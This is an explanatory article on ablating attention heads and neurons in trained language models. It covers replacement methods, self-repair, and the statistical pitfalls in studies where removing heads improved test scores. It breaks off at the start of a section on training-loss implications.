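# Trained network components whose removal improves performance

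## How a part of a trained network is removed and its effect measured

Researchers keep finding parts of trained neural networks whose deletion makes the network score better. This is surprising because gradient descent, the procedure that trains almost every modern neural network, adjusts each numerical weight in the direction that lowers a measure of error, so one would expect every part to end up useful or at worst idle. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) reports a large case in SmolLM3, an open language model with about three billion weights. Silencing at most three of its attention heads, with no retraining, raised its accuracy on arithmetic questions from 70.4% to 83.5%. The more familiar result is a loss of performance, as *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found. Zeroing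 as few as five well-chosen heads lowered scores on the targeted skill by up to 60% and left unrelated skills largely intact.

A component is any separable part of a network, such as an attention head, a neuron, a layer or a single weight. Ablation removes a component's contribution and leaves all other weights unchanged. Pruning removes components permanently, usually to make the network smaller. A beneficial ablation improves the network's performance on a stated measure and dataset. Much of the confusion on this subject comes from leaving one of those two unstated.

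### The network and its training

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. In the compact notation of Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, a layer that receives the vector x does two things in turn:

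x′ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running sum is the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds to it.

"Attn" stands for a group of attention heads working in parallel. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-understood type, the induction head. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B. The "MLP" (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the stream.

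After the last layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also very nearly a sum, with one term per component, and some of the terms are negative.

Training minimises the loss, which for language models is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats, and if it gives one tenth, the loss is 2.30. Gradient descent computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss on a batch of training text, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats with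 another batch.

The loss is an average, so it can fall while particular predictions get worse. Olsson and her co-workers observed this in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. As induction heads formed during training, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs, and worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Gradient descent also adjusts each weight according to how small changes affect the loss, without measuring the effect of removing the whole part.

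### What goes in the removed part's place

To ablate a head, a researcher runs the model on an input as far as that head, overwrites the head's output, lets all the later layers compute from the altered stream, and compares the score with that of the intact model on the same inputs. The awkward step is the overwriting. A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so something has to go in. If A(x) is the component's output on input x, the four common choices are these:

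| Method | What replaces A(x) | What remains of the component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The zero vector | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | The average of A over a dataset | Its constant part |
| Resample ablation | A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random | A realistic output, but for the wrong input |
| Optimal ablation | The single constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss | Whatever a constant can supply |

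Zero ablation, which seems the most natural way to remove a head, changes the head's gate, a number that multiplies its output, from 1 to 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since nothing in training makes it neutral. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation also removes the average.

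The choice between replacing a unit's output with zero and replacing it with its average matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the same units both ways and compared the resulting drops in performance on grammar tests. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the drops correlated at 0.988 or higher because the units' average output was almost exactly zero. In GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model on which a good deal of this research still relies, the correlation was 0.541, and the averages were often well away from zero. Later layers in such a model were trained with that constant always present, so removing it gives them an input that never occurred in training, regardless of what the head contributed to the task.

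*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can reduce performance. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the particular input, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. The replacement may lead later layers to treat the input as a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the outputs of the surviving components, giving a combination that never occurred in training.

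Resample ablation is the most exposed to spoofing, since the new value carries valid information about a different text. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, whose next-token accuracy was 60% when intact. Accuracy fell to about 50% under mean ablation and 48% under zero ablation. Under resampling it fell to between 18% and 27%, depending on whether the substitute values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text. The neurons were chosen in the same way each time, so the large gap between methods comes from the replacement values. The ranking was different in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, where resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss of all the methods once 90% of the neurons were removed.

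Li and Janson start from a question: what is the best performance the model could have achieved without this component? Their answer is to replace A(x) with the constant a⋆ defined by

a⋆ = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x; A = a), M(x) ) ]

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; A = a) is the prediction with the component's output fixed at a, L is the loss and E is the average over inputs from the task. The reasoning is short. Any replacement that ignores the input deletes all of the component's information about it. If one such replacement does worse than another, the difference cannot be due to deletion, so it must be spoofing. And no random replacement can beat the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses that individual constants give, and an average is never lower than its smallest member.

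No formula yields a⋆, so in practice the researchers start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the method on indirect object identification, a common task in this literature. A typical prompt introduces Mary and John, says that John gives someone a drink, and stops just before the recipient's name, which the model should predict is "Mary". For the median component of GPT-2 Small, the harm under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the harm under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. So on this task, most of the harm measured by the older methods came from the replacement. Optimal ablation does not fully eliminate spoofing, because if a component always transmits strong and exact information, there may be no constant that later layers treat as neutral.

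The formula above cannot detect beneficial ablations because it scores the ablated model against the intact model's own predictions, which makes the intact model perfect by construction. Li and Janson mention an alternative, scoring against the true next token, which can reveal improvements. But a⋆ is then a set of numbers fitted to the task's correct answers, which is a small amount of retraining, so part of any gain may come from the fitting rather than the removal.

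Spoofing usually adds harm, but a crude removal method can also artificially inflate performance, so a gain under such a method is not necessarily more convincing. *Through the Looking Glass* reports a test that kept only a small set of components responsible for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when it was a resampled value. Zeroing everything else also removes the components that lower the predicted token's logit, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

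Coding errors can also distort the measured effects. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for zeroing heads in GPT-2 Small and found that it did not zero them. A transformer computes each head's output separately and then mixes the outputs through one shared matrix. The program overwrote a slice of the result after the mixing, which removed part of every head's contribution. On a copying task, the effects it measured for the 144 heads had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

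### Direct effects, indirect effects and self-repair

A head can affect the prediction directly and indirectly. Its direct effect on a token is the term it adds to the sum that makes up that token's logit. Its indirect effect comes from later components, whose outputs change in response to the head's output. Ablation measures the two effects together, and they often have opposite signs.

In the most common pattern, usually called self-repair, later components change their output to compensate for the ablated one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the Mary-and-John task, in which three heads in GPT-2 Small appear to do most of the copying of the right name to the output. In the intact model, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Ablating all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate,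 so ablating only the three would make them seem nearly irrelevant. Ablating the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The broadest measurements come from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If nothing downstream depended on a head, ablating it would change the correct token's logit by exactly the change in the head's direct effect. Whatever is left over is self-repair:

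self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δ means "ablated minus intact" and DE is the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They resample-ablated every head of Pythia-1B, one at a time, over a million tokens of the Pile, the same body of text that its makers had used to train it. They found self-repair of many heads, especially in later layers, and found it in other model families as well.

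The repair was imperfect, so ablating a repaired head typically still left a small, noticeable loss. It was also very noisy. For the same head, repair could be nearly absent on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on the next, in which case the model did better without a head that had been helping it.

Some of this repair involves no component that could be described as a backup. The final rescaling step divides the stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. A head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter, and dividing by the smaller number S′ enlarges everything that is left. For a head in the last layer of certain models, with nothing else downstream, Rushing and Nanda derive

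Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

For example, if the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.05, the first term is +0.75 and the second is −0.525. The logit rises by 0.225 even though the ablated head had been adding to it. They observed this with a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M under zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream more than the other methods do. A higher logit does not necessarily mean a lower loss, because the same rescaling also affects the other tokens' logits. On average, the rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, though they offer this figure only as a rough indication.

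Over-repair can also show up in an average over a whole task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied six Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order. In each model they ablated heads that retrieve the right name in the Mary-and-John task, and they compared the models at the point where the ablation had removed 0.5 logits of those heads' direct contribution. They then accounted for the difference between this loss and the harm at the output. In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, leaving the margin 0.05 above its intact value. In the largest, with 12 billion weights, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. Much of the repair in the smallest model came from later heads that normally lower the answer's logit and lowered it less when earlier heads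 raised it less (copy suppression, covered in a later section).

A gain after ablation does not prove that the removed part was harmful. The retrieval heads in the small Pythia model were pushing towards the right answer, yet the model did slightly better without them. An ablation measures the combined effect of losing the part and of how the rest of the network responds to the loss.

Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that a single explanation covers why the rest of a network responds when a part is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one, and that "repair" is a misleading word for the response. Their models judged statements true or false, and one or two neurons in each model carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, they reduced it gradually from its normal strength, through a neutral midpoint, to the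 value it takes for the opposite answer, and measured how the components downstream changed. The response was close to a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat for a while and then rise. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the signal, including in the undisturbed model. On this account, ablation doesn't activate a backup; it removes a signal that other components were already opposing, and their opposition weakens as a result.

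Work on ordinary, unablated runs fits this picture. In five of the seven model families that Patrawala and co-workers examined, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Still, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one true-or-false task in detail, plus ten heads in GPT-2 Small, seven of which followed the rule. In their setting the final rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough 30%, so the two studies may not have measured quite the same thing. Ahmad and colleagues' argument does add another reason for care with zero, mean and resample ablation, because each method reduces the signal by an amount that the experimenter doesn't control and that varies with the data from prompt to prompt.

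### What "improves performance" can mean

A claim that removing a part improves a network can mean that the network does better on one task, on held-out data, on the training data, or on the whole training distribution. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another at all.

Removing these heads from SmolLM3 improved its arithmetic score by 13 points under one way of asking the questions and marking the answers. This doesn't show how the same ablation affects the model's French or general knowledge. Removing a head can improve performance on one task even when training has reached the best possible combined loss. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for a very small attention model that learns two conflicting tasks, where removing a particular head helps one task and hurts the other.

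"Held-out data" can mean data that was not used in the search for the component. Nguyen and his co-authors scored every head of SmolLM3 on 2,000 arithmetic questions, kept the ten most promising, tried all 175 combinations of up to three of them, settled on the best, and only then measured the gain on 1,000 other questions. Without that last step, the best combination might have scored well only by chance, since some of the hundreds of heads will seem harmful by chance. "Held-out data" can also mean data that the network was not trained on. A gain on such data suggests that the component had fitted accidental features of the training examples. Questions held out from the search may still have been used in training.

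Even on held-out data, accuracy can fail to show an ablation's effect. Huang found that GPT-2 Small had 0.0% accuracy on simple addition and 99.5% on the copying task. At 0%, an ablation could make the right answer much more probable without changing the score, and at 99.5% there is hardly any room for a gain. The log-probability of the right answer changes in both cases. It also helps to compare an ablation's effect with the effects of removing randomly chosen heads. Huang drew random sets of five heads, measured how removing each head separately affected copying, and averaged the effects within each set. The central 90% of these averages ranged from a benefit of 0.033 nats to a harm of 0.113 nats, so a tiny gain from removing a head is unremarkable.

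A network does better on the training data if its loss is lower on the examples that gradient descent used, and better on the training distribution if its expected loss is lower over the whole mix of text those examples came from. The two losses stay close when a model trains on most of its text only once. They can differ greatly when it trains on a small dataset many times, and a part may then help on the training data while hurting on the distribution.

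Only these last two claims bear directly on what training was optimising. Gradient descent lowers the loss on training examples, as a stand-in for the loss on the whole distribution. An arithmetic score differs from that objective in both the data it covers and the measure it uses, since the percentage of questions answered correctly is not the loss. If deleting a head lowers the loss over the training data as a whole, gradient descent failed to find an available improvement, and that needs explaining. Training may still have worked as intended if the deletion helps only with arithmetic.

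## Experiments in which removing attention heads raised test scores

An early case comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig's *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), a study of how many attention heads a transformer still needs after training. They examined the encoder of a model that translates English into French. The encoder, the half of the network that reads the English sentence, has six layers of sixteen heads. They zeroed those 96 heads one at a time, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and translated the same set of news sentences after each removal.

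They scored the translations with BLEU, a standard measure of how much of a machine's wording also appears in a human translation of the same text. If p₁ is the share of the machine's words that occur in the human version, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four, then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

B is the brevity penalty, which equals 1 if the machine translation is at least as long as the human one and less than 1 if it is shorter. The model was trained to minimise a loss other than BLEU, and removing a head can raise BLEU merely by making slightly short translations longer.

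The intact model scored 36.05. Eight of the 96 removals changed the score significantly at p < 0.01. Four of those raised it, by 0.15, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.24 points. The largest loss was 0.53 points. Michel and colleagues tested significance with a paired bootstrap. They drew 1,000 test sets by sampling sentences from the real one with replacement, scored both versions of the model on each, and counted how often the ranking reversed.

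If removing a head had no effect, a significance threshold of 0.01 would still produce about one false positive in 96 tests. That false positive is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so chance should produce about half a false gain on average, compared with the four gains observed. If the tests were independent, four or more gains would appear by chance in roughly one of every 650 sets of 96 tests.

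The 96 comparisons are not independent, though. Counting small changes, 71 of the removals raised BLEU and 22 lowered it. This is probably because every comparison uses the same intact model on the same sentences, since it would be odd if three quarters of the encoder's heads were harmful. If the intact model happened to score slightly low on those sentences by chance, all 96 differences would shift upwards together. The expected number of false positives is still about one, but several can occur together, so the one-in-650 figure overstates the evidence.

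The evidence also doesn't single out any particular head. A usual correction for 96 tests would require a p-value of about 0.0005, and 1,000 resamples can't resolve p-values below 0.001. Some of these removals probably did help on this test set, but by amounts that no reader of the translations would notice.

Michel and his co-authors worried about their small test sets too, and repeated the removals on a second set of noisier, less formal text. The effects of removing a head on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5. They found the same for BERT, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, when they compared two versions of that test. This is decent evidence that heads which matter a lot on one dataset matter on another, but weaker evidence about the gains, because a few heads whose removal greatly lowers scores on both datasets can produce such a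 correlation alone.

They also removed many heads in turn. Ordering the removals by the single-head results, with the apparently harmful heads first, did worse than ordering them by how sensitive the loss was to each head's gate. Either the small single-head gains were partly noise, or they did not accumulate as other heads were removed.

### A search for heads worth removing

Michel and colleagues removed each head and reported the effect, whereas Nguyen and colleagues looked specifically for improvements. Their October 2026 work, which produced the SmolLM3 arithmetic result, used three open models of about three billion weights each. SmolLM3 and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct have 576 heads each, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 672. They tested the models on four tasks: Arithmetic, MBPP (writing short Python programs from a description), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) and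 BoolQ (answering yes-or-no questions about a text).

For each of the 12 pairs of model and task, they ran the two-stage search described earlier for SmolLM3's arithmetic: first single heads, then combinations of up to three of the best ten. If two candidates tied on gain, they preferred the one whose removal spoiled fewer of the intact model's correct answers. For a model with 576 heads, this takes 741 evaluations. They chose the heads using a discovery set of 2,000 questions for every task except MBPP, which had 374, and measured the gain from removing the chosen heads on a separate test set. A failed search would not prove that no beneficial set exists, because the search skips any pair of heads that helps only when both are removed if neither looks promising alone.

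The separate test set matters because removing a head can raise a score by chance. Suppose a head is neither useful nor harmful, and zeroing it changes whether the model is right on 25 of a test's 500 questions, or 5%. Each of the 25 is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the net gain is the sum of 25 coin flips worth +1 or −1. Its average is zero and its standard deviation is √25 = 5 questions, or 1 percentage point. More generally, if a removal changes whether the model is right on a fraction f of n questions, the standard deviation of the gain in accuracy is √(f/n).

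Removing a single such head will rarely raise the score by more than 2 points. But if a researcher tries 576 of them and the score changes follow a bell curve, the largest will be on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The best removal will then appear to add about 3 points even though no head has any effect. Real removals tend to flip many of the same borderline questions, which reduces this effect somewhat but doesn't eliminate it.

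On the same assumptions, if 576 useless heads were removed one at a time, the best result would show a chance gain of about 1.5 points on 2,000 discovery questions and about 3.6 points on 374 MBPP questions. The expected gain from removing that same head is zero on fresh questions, where selection no longer inflates the result and only the ordinary sampling error of one comparison remains.

Accuracy on the fresh questions went up in all 12 pairs. The last column below gives the standard deviation expected from chance alone, √(f/n), assuming that the removal changes a fraction f = 0.1 of the answers. The true fraction isn't known, so the column is only a rough guide.

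| Model | Task | Intact | Heads removed | Gain (points) | Test questions | One s.d. of luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 70.40% | 83.50% | 13.10 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| SmolLM3 | BoolQ | 82.57% | 84.92% | 2.35 | 3,270 | 0.55 |
| SmolLM3 | HellaSwag | 75.75% | 77.05% | 1.29 | 10,042 | 0.32 |
| SmolLM3 | MBPP | 50.40% | 52.00% | 1.60 | 500 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Arithmetic | 89.50% | 90.90% | 1.40 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
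| Qwen2.5-3B | BoolQ | 80.21% | 82.35% | 2.14 | 3,270 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HellaSwag | 75.02% | 76.66% | 1.63 | 10,042 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MBPP | 60.40% | 62.20% | 1.80 | 500 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 68.00% | 74.30% | 6.30 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BoolQ | 78.72% | 81.25% | 2.54 | 3,270 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HellaSwag | 71.64% | 73.78% | 2.14 | 10,042 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MBPP | 47.80% | 53.00% | 5.20 | 500 | 1.4 |

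Three of these gains are less than one and a half standard deviations, too small to be convincing on their own: SmolLM3 solved eight more programming problems out of 500, Qwen solved nine more, and Qwen answered 14 more arithmetic questions correctly out of 1,000. The other nine gains are at least 3.7 standard deviations, assuming the removals changed a tenth of the answers. If they changed a fifth, those nine would still be at least 2.6. The size of a gain is a poor guide to its reliability. SmolLM3's 1.29-point gain on HellaSwag is the smallest in the table, but it is much harder to attribute to chance than Qwen's 1.80-point gain on the programming test, because HellaSwag has more than 10,000 questions.

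All 12 pairs improved, which is also some evidence that removing the selected heads helps. If the selected heads made no difference, each pair would have about an even chance of a gain, and all 12 would gain about once in 4,096 attempts. The general finding that this kind of search tends to turn up heads whose removal helps is therefore better supported than the weakest individual results.

The arithmetic gains vary a lot between models. In SmolLM3 the removal eliminated 44% of the errors. In Llama, which started from a slightly lower score, it eliminated about 20%, and in Qwen 13%. Something about SmolLM3 in particular, or about how it handles this test, must account for the size of the headline result. The search gives no clue as to what, since it finds heads by their effect on the score and doesn't examine what they compute. (The same paper's theorems offer one possible mechanism, conflict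 between tasks, which comes up later.)

Nguyen and his co-authors also note that they have not established whether a different sample of discovery questions would lead to the same heads, or to gains of the same size. Work on a related problem suggests that the heads could well change. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines methods for finding a circuit, the subset of a network's connections that accounts for most of its performance on a task. The study drew four samples of 1,000 examples from one pool of about 10,000 and ran the search on each. An existing method found noticeably different circuits each time, and a modified one was more consistent. Different sentence templates for the same task also activated distinct circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes instability caused by the sample of data from instability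 caused by the researcher's settings, such as the choice of altered input to compare with.

However, large effects can be quite stable. On the copying task in GPT-2 Small, Huang ranked all 144 heads by the effect of removing them, once on a discovery set and once on held-out data, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. The five heads that mattered most on the discovery set also had a larger held-out effect than random sets of heads, including sets matched to them by layer. Nguyen and colleagues report no such comparison with random heads for their 12 gains. It would show whether a gain depends on the chosen heads or whether removing many other sets of the same size would help nearly as much.

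The table also covers only the task each search targeted, and removing a head can raise the score on one test while severely lowering scores on others. Bair and colleagues found an extreme case while looking for essential heads. Zeroing one head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B cut the average mathematics score by 40.5 points and the average programming score by 43.5, but raised the average on tests of rhyming and of producing profanity by 21.3. This counts as a beneficial ablation on those tests under the definition used here, though hardly anyone would say it improved the model overall.

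### Gains scored on the questions that picked the head

Before the 2026 search, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) reported in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* that removing single heads can improve mathematical reasoning. The three researchers, who work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and did not write the 2026 study, zeroed heads one at a time in selected layers of four models. They had each altered model solve the 500 competition-style problems of the MATH500 benchmark. In three of the models, removing one particular head in the first layer brought accuracy close to zero, but many other removals seemed to help. In their most striking example, removing one head in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, raised its accuracy on counting and probability by 16 points.

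The 16-point gain is about what chance would produce. That category contains 38 of the 500 problems, so 16 points is six more problems solved. The four layers they examined in this model hold 48 heads. If each removal changes a tenth of the 38 answers at random, the best of the 48 will gain about four problems by luck. If each changes a fifth, the best will gain about six. They also picked the best head using the same problems on which they scored it, and a winner could have appeared in any of six other categories.

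The Hong Kong group summarise all four models by the difference between the best altered version and the intact model in each category, and report that this difference is consistently positive. It would be positive even if no head mattered, because the highest of a dozen or more noisy results is nearly always higher than a single noisy result.

Their detailed figures for layer 21 of the same model show the problem of the shared baseline again. On the 41 geometry problems, removing any of the twelve heads left the score level or raised it. It is more plausible that the intact model, the baseline for all twelve comparisons, scored low by chance on those problems than that every head in the layer is useless or harmful for geometry. Over all 500 problems, most of the twelve removals changed the total by nine or fewer, with some raising it and others lowering it.

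In the second half of their work, they trained a system called SPRINT on 1,500 separate problems to match the text of a question to the heads whose removal had led to right answers on similar questions. For each new question, SPRINT selects N heads, the model answers N times with a different one removed each time, and the question counts as solved if any answer is right. On test problems that SPRINT had not seen, this method solved more problems than the usual approach of randomly sampling N answers from the intact model, for nearly all values of N.

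This is a real held-out gain, but for N above 1 it is weak evidence that any heads are harmful. Even if each altered model is slightly worse than the intact one, several that fail on different problems can together solve more than the intact model does by answering repeatedly in much the same way. The advantage was largest for N between 1 and 4, though, and such variety can't explain the gain at N = 1. That result suggests that the best head to remove depends on the question and can be partly predicted from the question's wording. Part of the difference may arise because the intact model chose its words partly at random, while the altered models always took the likeliest word.

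### A few heads help, then performance collapses

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, came to head removal through a study of attention patterns. They ran StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, on Java files that its developers had not used in training. A head's attention weights form a grid, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each position it can attend to. The researchers treated these grids as images, trained a vision model to compress them, and grouped similar ones. They then trained a classifier to predict, from the type of pattern in each head, whether StarCoder2's next token would be right. The classifier was correct 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task.

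Next they used SHAP values, which estimate how far each input pushes a classifier's output in either direction, to find which heads the classifier relied on. They then zeroed between one and 800 heads, starting with the most influential, and reran StarCoder2 on 1,000 cases it had originally predicted correctly and 1,000 it had predicted incorrectly.

After a few heads were removed, the model corrected more errors than it introduced. The best result was on predicting the token that ends a line, where the largest StarCoder2 had a net gain of 271 correct predictions out of 2,000, or 13.6%. The best net gain on completing text strings was 112. Removing random heads caused only a gradual decline in performance, so the improvement depends on which heads are removed. The gain of 271 is far too large to be sampling error, even for the best of many settings.

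The 13.6% does depend on the artificial mixture of cases, half right and half wrong. Suppose the 271 came from 350 corrected errors and 79 new ones. (These two numbers are made up; only the difference is from the experiment.) Then the removal fixes 35% of the wrong predictions and breaks 7.9% of the right ones. On ordinary code, if the intact model is right 90% of the time, the change in accuracy is

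0.10 × 35% − 0.90 × 7.9% = 3.5 − 7.1 = −3.6 points

With these numbers, the removal lowers accuracy whenever the model starts above about 82%. If a sample contains an unusually large share of errors, any intervention has more wrong answers to correct and fewer right answers to change to wrong ones.

Scores rose when Katzy and colleagues removed the heads with the most negative SHAP values, which the classifier associates with wrong predictions, but also when they removed those with the most positive values, which it associates with correct ones. If SHAP values measured how much a head helps the model, removing the most positive heads should have lowered scores from the start. A head can be associated with correct predictions without helping the model make them.

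Performance collapsed as more heads were removed. In the smallest StarCoder2, which has 720 heads, string completion failed after the removal of 200 heads from the positive end of the ranking or 100 from the negative end. For line endings, it took twice as many. Past that point, every prediction was wrong. Katzy and colleagues suggest that the model contains several competing circuits that can do the same job, and that removing a few heads settles the competition in favour of one of them. Performance would then collapse when the last working circuit is cut. They offer this as a guess that needs more research, and their experiment can't distinguish it from other reasons why removing a few heads might improve performance while removing many destroys it.

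### Causal head gating

All these experiments remove a head from a model that is intact or has lost a few other heads. Whether a removal helps may depend on which other heads are present, but 576 heads have 2⁵⁷⁶ on-off combinations, too many to test. An alternative is to attach an adjustable gate to every head and use gradient descent to find a good setting for all the gates at once.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed attention heads to shrink translation models. They put a gate on each head, added a penalty for each open gate, and continued training. In an English-to-Russian model, they closed 38 of the 48 encoder gates and lost only 0.15 BLEU. But the encoder's weights were still changing as the gates closed, so the remaining heads could have taken over the work of the others. The result therefore shows how few heads the task needs, but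 not how removing heads would affect a finished network.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, froze every weight of the model and adjusted only the gates, each of which could take any value from 0 to 1. A gate that ends at 1 is hard to interpret. Its head may be essential, or the gate may have stayed open because closing it would have made no difference. To tell the two apart, they fitted the gates under opposite pressures, minimising

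−log P(correct text) − λ × Σ s(g)

where g is a gate and s(g) = ln(g / (1 − g)), clipped so that it can't grow without limit. The function s rises as the gate opens. A positive λ therefore rewards open gates and a negative λ rewards closed ones, in both cases gently enough that the prediction of the text remains the main concern. They first fitted the gates with λ = 0, to give both versions a common starting point, and then continued once with each sign.

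A head's role depends on how its gate responds to the two pressures. If the gate stays open even when λ rewards closing it, the head is facilitating, meaning the task depends on it. If the gate closes even when λ rewards opening it, the head is interfering. If the gate follows the pressure, open in one fit and closed in the other, the head is irrelevant. The scores are graded, so a head can be 0.7 interfering, for example.

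Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with between one and eight billion weights, using mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. They checked the labels by opening and closing individual gates while leaving the others at their fitted values. The correct text became more probable when they closed the gates of interfering heads and less probable when they closed those of facilitating heads. Closing the gates of irrelevant heads changed little.

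Then they repeated each fit with ten random seeds. If interference were a fixed property of a head, the same heads should score as interfering every time. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of heads with an interference score of at least 0.5 in at least one of the ten fits, and the second is the percentage that reached 0.5 in all ten.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B |
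|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 57.2 / 0.2 | 51.3 / 0.1 | 56.1 / 0.0 | 59.2 / 0.0 |
| Common sense | 41.0 / 0.0 | 52.4 / 0.0 | 55.7 / 0.0 | 22.2 / 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 / 0.4 | 13.8 / 1.3 | 47.2 / 0.1 | 21.2 / 1.0 |

In the largest model, about 600 of the 1,024 heads interfered with syntax in at least one fit, but none did in all ten. Which heads were facilitating also varied between fits, though less in mathematics, where up to 38.3% of heads were facilitating in every fit.

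Whether removing a head helps can depend on which other heads remain. Suppose two heads each add 1 to some quantity, and the model performs best when the total is 1. With both heads present the total is 2, so removing either one improves performance, but removing both brings the total to 0, which is as far from the target as before. Each head is therefore harmful when the other is present and useful when the other is gone. A procedure that adjusts both heads' gates may close either one, depending on chance details of the fit, and the head it closes gets the label "interfering". That label is correct for that combination of gates but doesn't describe a fixed property of the head.

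Most heads, then, can be called harmful only relative to a task and a set of other active heads. In the single-head experiments, any gain from removing a head therefore depends on the intact model's particular combination of heads, and a different removal might have produced the same gain.

In the 3-billion-weight model without instruction tuning, 1.3% of the heads, about nine out of 672, interfered with mathematics in all ten fits. If chance alone assigned the labels at the same overall rate, a head would essentially never be labeled as interfering in all ten. These nine are therefore better candidates for heads that harm performance on mathematics regardless of what the other heads are doing, at least across the ten combinations the fits found.

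An older approach deals with the dependence on context by averaging over it. *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) estimated the Shapley value of each of the 144 heads in a multilingual model. This value, a quantity from game theory, is the average change in the score when a head joins a randomly chosen group of the other heads. A head with a negative value does harm on average, even if it helps in some groups. Held and Yang removed every head with a negative value, separately for each language. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose in all 15 languages, by 1.59 points on average, from 0.37 in Swahili to 3.78 in Chinese. On labelling parts of speech, six of 13 languages improved, and the other seven had no negative heads to remove. Removing heads at random had no effect or lowered scores on both tests.

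## What a finished training run implies about removing a part

The experiments above mostly measured test scores. Whether removing a part could also lower the training loss depends on where training stopped and where the part is in the network. The derivation below uses textbook calculus and is not a published result, except where it cites a paper.

### Weakening a part slightly

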